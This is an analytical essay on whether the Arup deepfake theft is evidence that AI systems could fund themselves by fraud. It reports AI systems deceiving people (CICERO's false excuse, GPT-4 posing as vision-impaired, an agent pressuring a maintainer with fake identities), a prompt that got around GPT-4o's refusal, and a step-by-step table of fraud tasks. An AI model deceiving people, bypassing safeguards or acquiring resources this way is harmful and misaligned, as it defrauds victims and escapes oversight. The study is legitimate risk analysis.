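The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), the first in the series, divides risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. It lists AI-enabled scams under malicious use, among the relatively well-evidenced examples. The full *International AI Safety Report* (2025) also treats fraud as something criminals do with fake content, and mentions high-profile cases in which "bank executives were persuaded to transfer millions of dollars".

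That description doesn't fit Arup, an engineering firm whose finance employee made the transfers. It may refer to the older US$35 million voice fraud involving a bank manager, or it may loosely summarize several cases. The passage doesn't name Arup, so anyone who cites it as expert confirmation of the Arup story is assuming the connection.

In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues again classify fraud as malicious use, and mention "executives authorising transfers of millions to fraudsters". One of the sources they cite for that sentence is a paper about the AI Incident Database. The database lists the Arup theft, so they may have had it in mind. In the same section, they also mention scammers who impersonate executives, which fits the Arup case better. They draw few conclusions from such incidents, and say that limited systematic data on the frequency and severity of AI-enabled crime makes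 it hard to assess how much AI increases the overall risk.

The report discusses loss of control separately, under malfunctions, and defines it as AI systems operating outside anyone's control when regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. Its list of relevant capabilities includes deception, persuasion, acting autonomously, evading oversight, and an AI system making and maintaining copies of itself, but not making realistic media. The report calls the list non-exhaustive, so the omission doesn't prove that realistic media was considered irrelevant, but it evidently wasn't considered central to the problem.

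They define deception there as behaviour that systematically produces false beliefs in others, including beliefs about the AI system's own objectives and actions. Their examples are mostly laboratory experiments, but they also include the game-playing AI CICERO, which falsely claimed to have been on the phone with its girlfriend. According to Park and colleagues, CICERO gave this excuse when a human player asked where it had been during a ten-minute outage. The excuse cost nobody any money, but it is better evidence of deception by AI than the Arup video, because CICERO produced the falsehood itself in reply to a question.

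Bengio and colleagues make one connection that could support using the Arup case as evidence. In a section on manipulation, they mention criminals who use AI-generated content to get money out of people. They also write that manipulative content could help AI systems evade oversight, and that much of the section's evidence is relevant across these risks. This is a reasonable point about human weaknesses, since a person who can be fooled by a fake may be easier to fool whether a human or an AI system is behind it. But they don't claim that deepfake thefts show AI systems committing fraud on their own.

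The reports in the series concern general-purpose AI, which can perform a wide variety of tasks. Nobody has named the software the Arup fraudsters used, but specialised programs are enough to clone a voice and match it to a face. If the fraudsters used such programs, the theft is even weaker evidence about whether a general-purpose system could plan a fraud.

Incident databases use a broader standard. An entry in the OECD's *AI Deepfakes Cause Political, Financial, and Reputational Harm Globally* (2025), from a monitor that collects news about AI harms, covers an article on deepfakes of executives and a loss of about US$25 million. The entry doesn't name Arup, but the sum and method match. The monitor classes the event as an AI incident because "the AI system's use directly led to harm", and lists the system's task as content generation. This standard includes cases where people use AI to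 deceive others. The entry also calls the AI system's role in the scam "pivotal", but the evidence about Arup doesn't support so strong a claim, because nobody knows whether the employee would have paid without the call.

The Arup entry in the AI Incident Database has a more careful title, which begins "Alleged Deepfake CFO Scam" and says that the scam "reportedly" cost the firm US$25 million. An entry in either database means that AI was involved in a reported harm, not that an AI system decided to cause it. A rising number of entries therefore would not show that AI systems are becoming more inclined to deceive.

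### From a deepfake fraud to an AI system that funds itself

None of these passages uses the Arup theft to argue that an AI system could support itself by crime. But shorthand such as "AI stole US$25 million" can lead readers to that conclusion because it leaves out the people who carried out the theft. Such a system would be capable of autonomous resource acquisition, which means obtaining money, accounts or computing power without human help and keeping control of them. It would no longer need its developer to pay for the computers it runs on.

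One large theft could go a long way. If renting an advanced AI chip cost US$2 an hour, a figure chosen for illustration, US$25.6 million would pay for about 1,460 chips running continuously for a year. The argument from Arup would therefore be important if it worked. It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Synthetic media made an employee send millions to criminals.
2. AI systems can do the remaining tasks in such a fraud.
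3. They can do them together, without people, and keep the money.
4. Therefore an AI system could fund itself by fraud.

The case supports only the first premise, and only in a weaker form. The fake meeting was probably one of several causes of the payments and, according to the police, involved no interaction. The evidence supports the weaker claim that recorded fakes helped people persuade one employee, who had almost no chance to speak, to send HK$200 million.

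Weakening the first premise makes the second harder to establish. If the fakes on the call had answered questions by themselves, AI software would already have done some of the talking. They did not, so the remaining tasks include all the conversation, as well as choosing the victim, inventing the pretext, directing the payments and obtaining the accounts. The Arup case shows which tasks somebody had to do but gives no example of an AI system doing them, so support for the second premise would have to come from tests of AI systems or from other crimes.

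The third premise requires coordination between the tasks as well as success at each one. The messages have to agree with what the fake executive said on the call, the accounts have to be ready before the victim pays, and the account names have to suit the story. Bengio and colleagues similarly write that loss of control in general would require AI systems to combine several capabilities in sequence, over long periods and in real-world conditions. People apparently coordinated the tasks in the Arup fraud.

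An AI system would also have a problem keeping the money, because each of the bank accounts that received Arup's payments needed a holder. The *International AI Safety Report* of 2025 notes that fake content can be used to set up accounts in a victim's name, but presents this as identity theft by criminals. If an AI system instead relied on a willing account holder, that person could keep the money, talk to the police or stop cooperating.

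Cryptocurrency would avoid part of this difficulty, because whoever has a wallet's secret key can spend what is in it, and software can store a key. But the system would first have to get the money as cryptocurrency. A finance employee who will pay into a company's bank account for a supposed business deal may well refuse to pay into an anonymous wallet. If the system took a bank transfer and converted the money later, it would still need the bank account.

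An AI system with permission to make a company's payments might not need this kind of fraud, because it could take money more directly than by staging a meeting with a fake chief financial officer. Bengio and colleagues list opening accounts and initiating financial transactions among the permissions that affect how much harm a system could do. The Arup theft is therefore a poor guide to how autonomous resource acquisition would most likely begin, as well as weak evidence that it is possible.

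Even a successful argument would show only that an AI system could fund itself, not that any system would try. Bengio and colleagues treat a system's capabilities and its propensity to use them harmfully as separate questions. The software used in the Arup theft had no objective concerning its victim, so it can't help answer the question about propensity.

The Arup theft doesn't support the second and third premises, but other evidence could, and the premises could become true as AI systems improve. The conclusion could still be true even though this argument for it fails.

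### The claim that the case says nothing about AI risk

The fraud is still evidence about AI risk even though people ran it. Criminals using AI as a tool are one of the risks that researchers study, and the loss to Arup was the same whether or not the software had an objective. Park and colleagues, who write about learned deception, also list fraud among the dangers, because people could use deceptive AI systems to run scams tailored to individuals on a large scale. A company deciding how to approve payments needs to know that a familiar face on a screen may be fake, regardless of whether a person or an AI chose to deceive.

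The theft also suggests that a more capable AI system could cause serious harm of this kind without a body, which some people find hard to imagine. An employee moved HK$200 million on the instructions of people who, as far as anyone has reported, never appeared in person.

That lesson is older than deepfakes, since the criminals who robbed Ubiquiti in 2015 also did it from a distance. The Arup case adds a narrower lesson, that a video call with several apparent colleagues can fail as a check on a suspicious message, even though many employees would have considered it a good one. At Arup, the call probably made the deception more convincing. A company could not rely on seeing a face to keep out an AI system, whatever the system's other limits.

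The human labour in the fraud shows how one group of criminals chose to work in January 2024, not the limits of what AI systems can do now. The group might have worked the same way even if software could have done more, and the software has changed since. The case is therefore little evidence for or against the claim that AI systems can carry out such a fraud alone.

A stronger reply is that an AI system, though it has no bank account or face of its own, might pay or trick people into supplying what it lacks. Criminals in Hong Kong already buy accounts from strangers online, and a seller who never meets the buyer might not notice that the buyer is software. Park and colleagues give a small example of an AI system getting human help by deception. GPT-4 got a person to solve a CAPTCHA, a test that websites use to keep out automated programs, by pretending to be a human with a vision disability.

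This is a good reason not to assume that tasks requiring people are permanently closed to AI systems. Still, getting a stranger to solve a short puzzle is much easier than finding someone who will risk prison by lending an account to receive millions. Accomplices would also change the argument about self-funding, because a system that relies on people to open accounts is not strictly autonomous. The third premise would have to be that an AI system could direct people, some of them unaware of what they were helping, and still keep control of the money.

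The Arup employee made 15 transfers for strangers, believing that the chief financial officer had ordered them, which shows that this kind of unwitting help is possible on a very large scale. But nobody has produced evidence that an AI system recruited the employee, found the account holders or directed any of them.

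## Which of the human steps AI systems have been shown to perform

In experiments, AI systems have written phishing emails without help, kept up a false identity in conversation for a week and moved money on a real bank's website. People probably did the equivalent work in the Arup fraud, so these results are evidence about whether an AI system could do the parts of the fraud that recorded footage could not. The evidence is much stronger for writing and conversation than for anything involving bank accounts.

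Nearly all the evidence comes from people who had agreed to take part in a study, not from victims of crime. Researchers can't steal from participants, so they measure a harmless substitute, such as clicking a link, installing an app or donating up to £1. Participants may comply more readily than a finance employee would because they have nothing to lose, but they may also be warier than usual because they know they are in a study. Nobody knows how large either effect is, so a 50% success rate in an experiment doesn't mean that half of finance departments would pay.

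If a 2024 model could do a task, later models almost certainly can, but a 2024 model's failure at a task is weak evidence that a model released in late 2026 would also fail.

### Research and first contact

The Arup fraud began with an email in the chief financial officer's name. By the end of 2024, software could write a phishing email about as well as an expert, according to *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024). Spear phishing is phishing tailored to a particular person. For 88% of the participants in the paper's experiment, an automated search tool found accurate and useful information that a language model could use in its emails.

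Of the people who received fully automated emails, 54% clicked the link, the same share as for emails by human experts. Having a person work with the AI raised the rate only to 56%. The rate for control emails was 12%. According to the paper, several studies from the year before had found that AI models needed a person's help to match experts. AI may therefore have been unable to write phishing emails as effective as an expert's on its own when the fraudsters wrote to Arup in January 2024.

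A later test was much less successful. Heiding and Lermen (2025, *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*) sent 268 AI-written emails to 108 older volunteers in California who had agreed to join a behavioural study about email. Twelve volunteers (11%) clicked a link, or about 4.5 for every 100 emails sent.

This result doesn't mean that AI had become worse at phishing. The sample email in the paper offered free coffee at a charity event, and the only personal detail it used was the recipient's name, so it was closer to mass phishing than to spear phishing. The volunteers also received up to three emails within a few days, which may have made them more suspicious. People did most of the work other than writing the emails, from recruiting the recipients to setting up the website the emails linked to.

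Heiding and Lermen also tested whether developers' safeguards would stop a fraudster from getting such text. They sent 40 requests to each of six models, using four approaches that ranged from blunt demands to elaborate cover stories. Claude and GPT-5 were the least likely to help, but each of the other four models complied with at least one approach at least 70% of the time, so a fraudster refused by one model in 2025 could have gone to another. Meta's model produced one email even though the researchers had written in the prompt that the goal was to scam people for money.

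More recent work suggests that personal details make AI-written phishing hard to recognise. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) describes emails that a language model wrote using people's public social media posts. Participants rated how suspicious several emails seemed, without knowing that the study concerned AI-generated phishing. Compared with harmless emails, they rated genuine phishing emails 1.61 points more suspicious and the AI-written ones 0.36 points less suspicious.

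Those are ratings, and people don't always act on their suspicions. The Arup employee reportedly doubted the first email and joined the meeting anyway.

The researchers in these experiments chose the recipients themselves rather than asking software to pick a company or work out which employee could release HK$200 million. If the Arup fraudsters found the right person by contacting several people in the office, software could easily do the same, though each extra email would give the company another chance to notice the fraud.

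### Conversation with the victim

After the first email, the fraudsters had to keep the employee cooperating through a week of payments. They gave their later instructions by instant message, so experiments on text conversation are the most relevant to this step.

#### Persuading people to give money

The largest experiments are in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). Several of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models. In one experiment, 2,888 people had a text conversation and then decided how much of a £1 bonus to donate to Save the Children. Some talked to the AI model Claude Opus 4.6 and others to one of 18 professional fundraisers, without being told which. A control group talked to an AI about something unrelated.

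People who talked to the fundraisers gave 6.6 pence more on average than the control group, and people who talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more. The fundraisers had good reason to try hard, since they earned £140 an hour and the best could win up to £1,000. The researchers told the AI to explain what a donation would achieve, and it then held the conversations by itself.

This is good evidence that an AI system can persuade people to give away real money, but the amounts were tiny, the charity was genuine, and the AI didn't have to impersonate someone the participant knew. The Arup employee was moving an employer's money in transfers averaging HK$13 million, which should call for more caution. But once the employee believed that the order came from a senior executive, the fraudsters may not have needed much skill at persuasion.

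In their experiments on political opinions, Hackenburg and colleagues also found that the AI systems probably succeeded because they wrote longer replies much faster than people, which would be hard to do while impersonating an executive. The AI systems' replies averaged 294 words and took less than a second, while champion debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers made the AI write at roughly the debaters' length and speed, its advantage over debaters who had received extra coaching disappeared.

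An AI system posing as a busy chief financial officer on WhatsApp would have to write short messages and pause between them to avoid suspicion. Doing so would probably remove its advantage over the best human persuaders, but it might still match them, which would be more than enough skill for most frauds.

The participants were also poor at noticing falsehoods. Their sense that the persuader had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the persuader's claims that were inaccurate. Those claims were about public policy and hard to check during a chat, but an employee can check a claim about a secret company deal by calling headquarters, as the Arup employee eventually did.

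When the researchers offered participants a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later, the earlier conversations no longer had a detectable effect on donations. This hardly matters to a thief, who needs the victim to believe the story only until the money is gone.

#### Keeping up a false identity for a week

*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) studied deception over a longer period. In the study, 22 participants chatted on WhatsApp with two partners for seven days, about as long as the Arup payments took. The participants believed both partners were people, but one was an AI agent. Both partners followed plans drawn from romance scammers' playbooks, although the researchers kept the conversations platonic.

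A language model alone would have replied instantly in perfect paragraphs and never started a conversation, which would have revealed that it was not human, so the researchers built software around it. Each morning the software gave the model its character's life story, a plan for the day, summaries of earlier days and the last 20 messages. It also split replies into short bursts, added typing errors and delays, and determined when to send a message after a long silence.

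On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. The AI agent succeeded with 46% of participants (about ten people), and the human partners succeeded with 18% (about four). Participants also scored the agent higher on trust.

The comparison with people is weak evidence that AI would outperform real criminals. The human partners were university staff with six hours of training, and they recommended a puzzle app while the agent recommended a productivity app. Some participants may have wanted the productivity app more. Ten of the 32 participants who enrolled also left before the end, though for reasons unrelated to the study.

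The experiment is better evidence that an AI agent can maintain a false identity for a week, because this finding doesn't depend on how well the human partners did. The agent sometimes forgot a participant's name or introduced itself twice, but participants accepted excuses such as being forgetful that day. One participant asked whether the partner was using AI to answer, and believed the agent's explanation that it was typing between work projects. The researchers had ordered the agent to pose as a human but didn't write these excuses, so the experiment is an example of AI deceiving people as well as of people using AI to deceive.

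However, after the researchers revealed that one partner was an AI, 20 of the 22 participants correctly identified which one. Hindsight probably helped, but the result suggests that people overlooked clues they could have noticed if they had been looking. The participants had also never met the person the agent claimed to be. An agent imitating a real chief financial officer would have to avoid contradicting what colleagues knew about that person.

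Gressel and colleagues also interviewed 145 people who had worked inside scam operations in Southeast Asia, many of them victims of human trafficking. All 34 people interviewed from late 2024 onwards reported using ChatGPT in their daily work. Workers typically pasted a scam victim's messages into ChatGPT, asked for a reply and copied the result back into the chat. Criminals were therefore using AI to write to real victims, but a person still relayed the messages.

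#### Telephone conversations

Voice is harder for an AI system than text because a long pause can reveal that the caller is a machine. A typical system turns the victim's speech into text, has a language model write an answer, and turns that answer back into speech. *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues, 2024) describes such a system for vishing (phishing by voice), called ViKing and built from commercial services. A person gave ViKing a telephone number, the victim's name, a character to play and a goal, and it then handled the call alone.

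The researchers recruited 240 people to play employees of an invented company who had access to sensitive information. ViKing got 52% of them to reveal some of that information. The rate was 77% among people given no warning about such calls and 33% among those given the strongest warning. Each successful attack cost between US$0.50 and US$1.16.

The participants were protecting fictitious data for a fictitious employer, so the rates probably exaggerate how much real employees would reveal. The difference between the groups is more informative because all of them had the same artificial task. It suggests that warnings prevent many such deceptions but leave a substantial number of people vulnerable. ViKing also used ready-made voices rather than clones of voices the participants knew.

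*ScamAgents* (2025) compared 50 simulated scam dialogues by an AI agent with 50 transcripts of real scam calls. Human raters gave the agent an average of 3.4 for plausibility and 3.6 for persuasiveness, slightly below the real calls' 3.6 and 3.9. This is evidence that the agent could write a believable script, but the study didn't test it in calls with real people.

### Live faces and voices

According to police, the Arup call used recorded fakes that could not respond. To hold a live video conversation, an AI system would need to generate a convincing voice and face quickly enough to keep up, and use a language model to generate the words. Researchers have mostly tested these parts separately.

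Voice cloning has the strongest results. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (2024), listeners heard pairs of clips and judged whether the same person was speaking in both. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of that speaker's voice, the median listener answered "same" 83.3% of the time. The median was 100% for two real clips of one person and 11.1% for clips of two different people with similar voices, so listeners weren't just answering "same" to everything.

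A voice can resemble the right person and still sound artificial. *The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust* summarises what appears to be the same research and adds that listeners recognised cloned voices as AI-generated only about 60% of the time. The 80% figure for voice clones in the *International AI Safety Report* probably also comes from this research, so it should not count as a separate finding.

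Fake video fares worse, at least with viewers who are looking for fakes. *BabelFake* (2026) reports how often people judged various recorded clips to be real. They accepted 87.6% of genuine videos but only 43.4% of fakes made with KeySync, a program that uses a soundtrack to drive a speaker's face. The soundtrack made a large difference:

| Program that altered the video | Judged real with a genuine voice recording | Judged real with the least convincing synthetic voice |
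|---|---|---|
| KeySync | 63% | 25% |
| LatentSync | 67% | 17% |

Hong Kong police described the Arup footage as video with AI-generated voices, which is the less convincing combination in this table. The Arup fraudsters may have used better commercial tools, but the employee also had less reason to examine the picture than someone asked to judge whether a clip was real. The results therefore give some support to the view that the staging of the meeting helped deceive the employee.

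For live video, researchers have mostly tested face swaps with a person in front of the camera. *DeepFake Detection in Dyadic Video Calls using Point of Gaze Tracking* (2025) describes a program that needed only one photograph of the person being impersonated. The program took 11 to 12 minutes to process ten minutes of high-definition video, slightly too slow for a live call, but it would have been fast enough at a lower resolution. In *Not All Challenges Are Equal* (2026), a proof-of-concept study with six volunteers, a single computer swapped faces in real time and fed the result into a virtual camera.

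The scam workers Gressel and colleagues interviewed said that brief video calls with swapped faces were routine.

Newer programs can work without a human performer. Huang et al. (2025), in *Live Avatar*, generated talking faces from audio as it arrived, and reported that the face still matched its reference picture after 10,000 seconds, or about two and three-quarter hours. *EchoAvatar* (2026) describes software that animates an avatar's body from speech and can connect to any voice agent, including ChatGPT's voice mode. If the user interrupts, the voice agent stops talking.

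The parts needed for a fake executive who answers questions without a human performer therefore exist. But these two projects measured or demonstrated the quality of the animation, not whether anyone mistook the result for a colleague. None of these experiments connected a language model to a live likeness of a real person and tested it on somebody who knew that person. Such a test would matter because errors could accumulate. Each stage, from transcribing the question to moving the lips, adds delay, and a convincing face would not help if the answer came too late or included something the real executive would never say.

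### Bank accounts, identity checks and payments

An AI system has transferred money on a real bank's website, but only after a researcher gave it access. In *Voice-Enabled AI Agents can Perform Common Scams*, Fang, Bowman and Kang (2024) gave GPT-4o a voice, tools for operating a web browser, and a prompt that got around its refusal to handle passwords in some circumstances. In one test, the agent tried a telephone scam on a researcher playing a Bank of America customer who believed whatever it said.

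In the successful run, the agent introduced itself as a bank employee and asked for the customer's username and password. It entered them on the bank's website, asked for the security code sent to the customer's device, and then made the transfer. The process took 26 actions and about three minutes. The agent made several mistakes, such as failing to enter the amount, but tried again until it succeeded. The researchers confirmed that the money had moved.

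The agent managed this once in five attempts. That result is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 1% to 70%, so it shows that the task was possible but almost nothing about how reliable the agent was. Across all five types of scam, the agent succeeded in nine of 25 attempts. Two of those were transfers from a cryptocurrency wallet, which cost an average of 12 cents each. Many of the failures came from mishearing a username or password, which better speech recognition would reduce.

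The Arup employee made the payments, so Fang and colleagues' test is relevant mainly to the next step, moving the money out of the five receiving accounts, and only if the agent already controlled them. Fang and colleagues didn't ask their agent to open an account, pass an identity check or hide where the money went.

AISI's *RepliBench* (2025) came closer to testing whether an AI system could open bank accounts. It tests whether an AI system could obtain resources and copy itself to other computers without help. The models of early 2025 could do many of the separate tasks, including setting up rented computers, but they struggled with the "know your customer" checks that financial companies use to verify customers' identities. Those models are now well behind the best ones, so the result is a poor guide to what an AI system could do in late 2026. Still, the most relevant test does not support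 the claim that an AI system could have supplied the five bank accounts used in the Arup theft.

Criminals have used AI to help create false identities. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, listed "synthetic identity services powered by AI" among the fraud cases its investigators had studied (2025). An identity that passes one company's check may fail at a bank, and even if it passes, the account might not stay open while it receives HK$40 million. None of the experiments tested an AI system against a real bank's account-opening process, so there is no success rate to compare with that of the people who supply mule accounts.

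### Whole frauds

Neither the police and court accounts of deepfake fraud nor the experiments include a case in which an AI system ran the whole fraud, from choosing the target to cashing out the proceeds. One such case would be better evidence than any number of tests of separate tasks.

Scam workers told Gressel and colleagues of AI being used to automate first contact, but none reported software running the whole trust-building stage or an entire scam. In one operation of about 300 people, 87% of the staff contacted victims and built trust, work that the researchers thought software could take over. But trafficked labour still cost less than access to AI models. The operations also handed victims to senior specialists before taking large sums, because a mistake at that point could waste weeks of work.

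Cheaper AI would remove the first obstacle, cost. The second, criminals' reluctance to trust the software with a valuable victim, might last longer. An AI system acting for itself would face neither obstacle, because it would have no workers to compare costs with and nobody to hand the victim to. The scammers' habits are therefore better evidence of what criminals preferred in 2025 than of what AI systems could do.

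The lack of a known case is also only moderate evidence that none has occurred. Victims see messages and a bank account number, which would look much the same whether a person or an AI agent had sent them. A developer can see how criminals use its own models, but not what they do with a model running on the criminals' own computers.

AI systems now do more of the work in computer intrusion. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers misuse the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including scams and fraud. Reuters' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reports that Anthropic said criminals and state-backed hackers were using AI to carry out large portions of cyberattacks, often with humans overseeing rather than operating hands-on.

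This makes it more plausible that an AI agent could coordinate the online parts of a fraud. But an intruder can do most of the work through computers, while the Arup fraudsters also needed an employee's trust and other people's bank accounts. In Anthropic's cases, humans also chose to launch the attacks.

AISI's *Incident Report* (August 2026) describes an AI agent that, during a test, used false online identities to press a real software maintainer to accept malicious code. The maintainer refused. Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone, so this is closer to deception by AI than the Arup theft is. However, no money was taken, and AISI could not be certain that the agent understood it was dealing with a real person.

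Multiplying results from the separate experiments would give a very poor estimate of the chance of a complete fraud. Taking 54% for the email, 46% for the request after a week of chat and 20% for the bank transfer gives about 5%, but each percentage comes from different people doing something other than sending company money to a thief. The calculation also leaves out the bank accounts, for which there is no figure. A useful estimate would need one system to attempt the whole sequence, with the same false story running through the messages, the call and the payment instructions.

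The table below lists each task in the Arup fraud with the strongest evidence that an AI system can do it. "Shown in the field" means criminals have used AI for the task against real victims, though people may have directed it. "Partly shown" means an AI system has done only part of the task, or a similar but easier one. "Not found" means these experiments and incident accounts contain no example, which does not prove that AI systems can't do it.

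| Task in the Arup fraud | Strongest evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the firm | People chose the targets in the fraud experiments | Not found |
| Finding an employee able to pay and learning who the colleagues were | An automated search found useful information about 88% of participants, but did not have to find out who could approve payments | Partly shown |
| Collecting footage | No experiment gave an AI agent this task | Not found |
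| Writing the pretext and messages | Scam workers told Gressel and colleagues that they used ChatGPT to draft replies to victims | Shown in the field, with people choosing what to send |
| Making contact | Fully automated emails got as many clicks as those by human experts | Shown in tests |
| Producing the fake voices and video | Fraudsters used recorded deepfakes at Arup and in later cases | Shown in the field, with people directing |
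| Holding a live conversation on a call | ViKing, built by Figueiredo and colleagues, handled telephone calls alone; live avatars can connect to voice agents, but nobody tested them as impersonators of a colleague | Shown in tests for voice, partly shown for video |
| Steering the payments by message | An AI agent kept up a false identity for a week and got 46% of participants to install an app, but asked for no money | Partly shown |
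| Forging signatures | No experiment tested this | Not found |
| Supplying five bank accounts | Models struggled with identity checks in *RepliBench* | Not found |
| Moving the money on | The agent built by Fang and colleagues completed one of five transfers at a real bank, using a login that a researcher supplied | Partly shown |
| Carrying out the whole fraud without people | No experiment or police account describes this | Not found |
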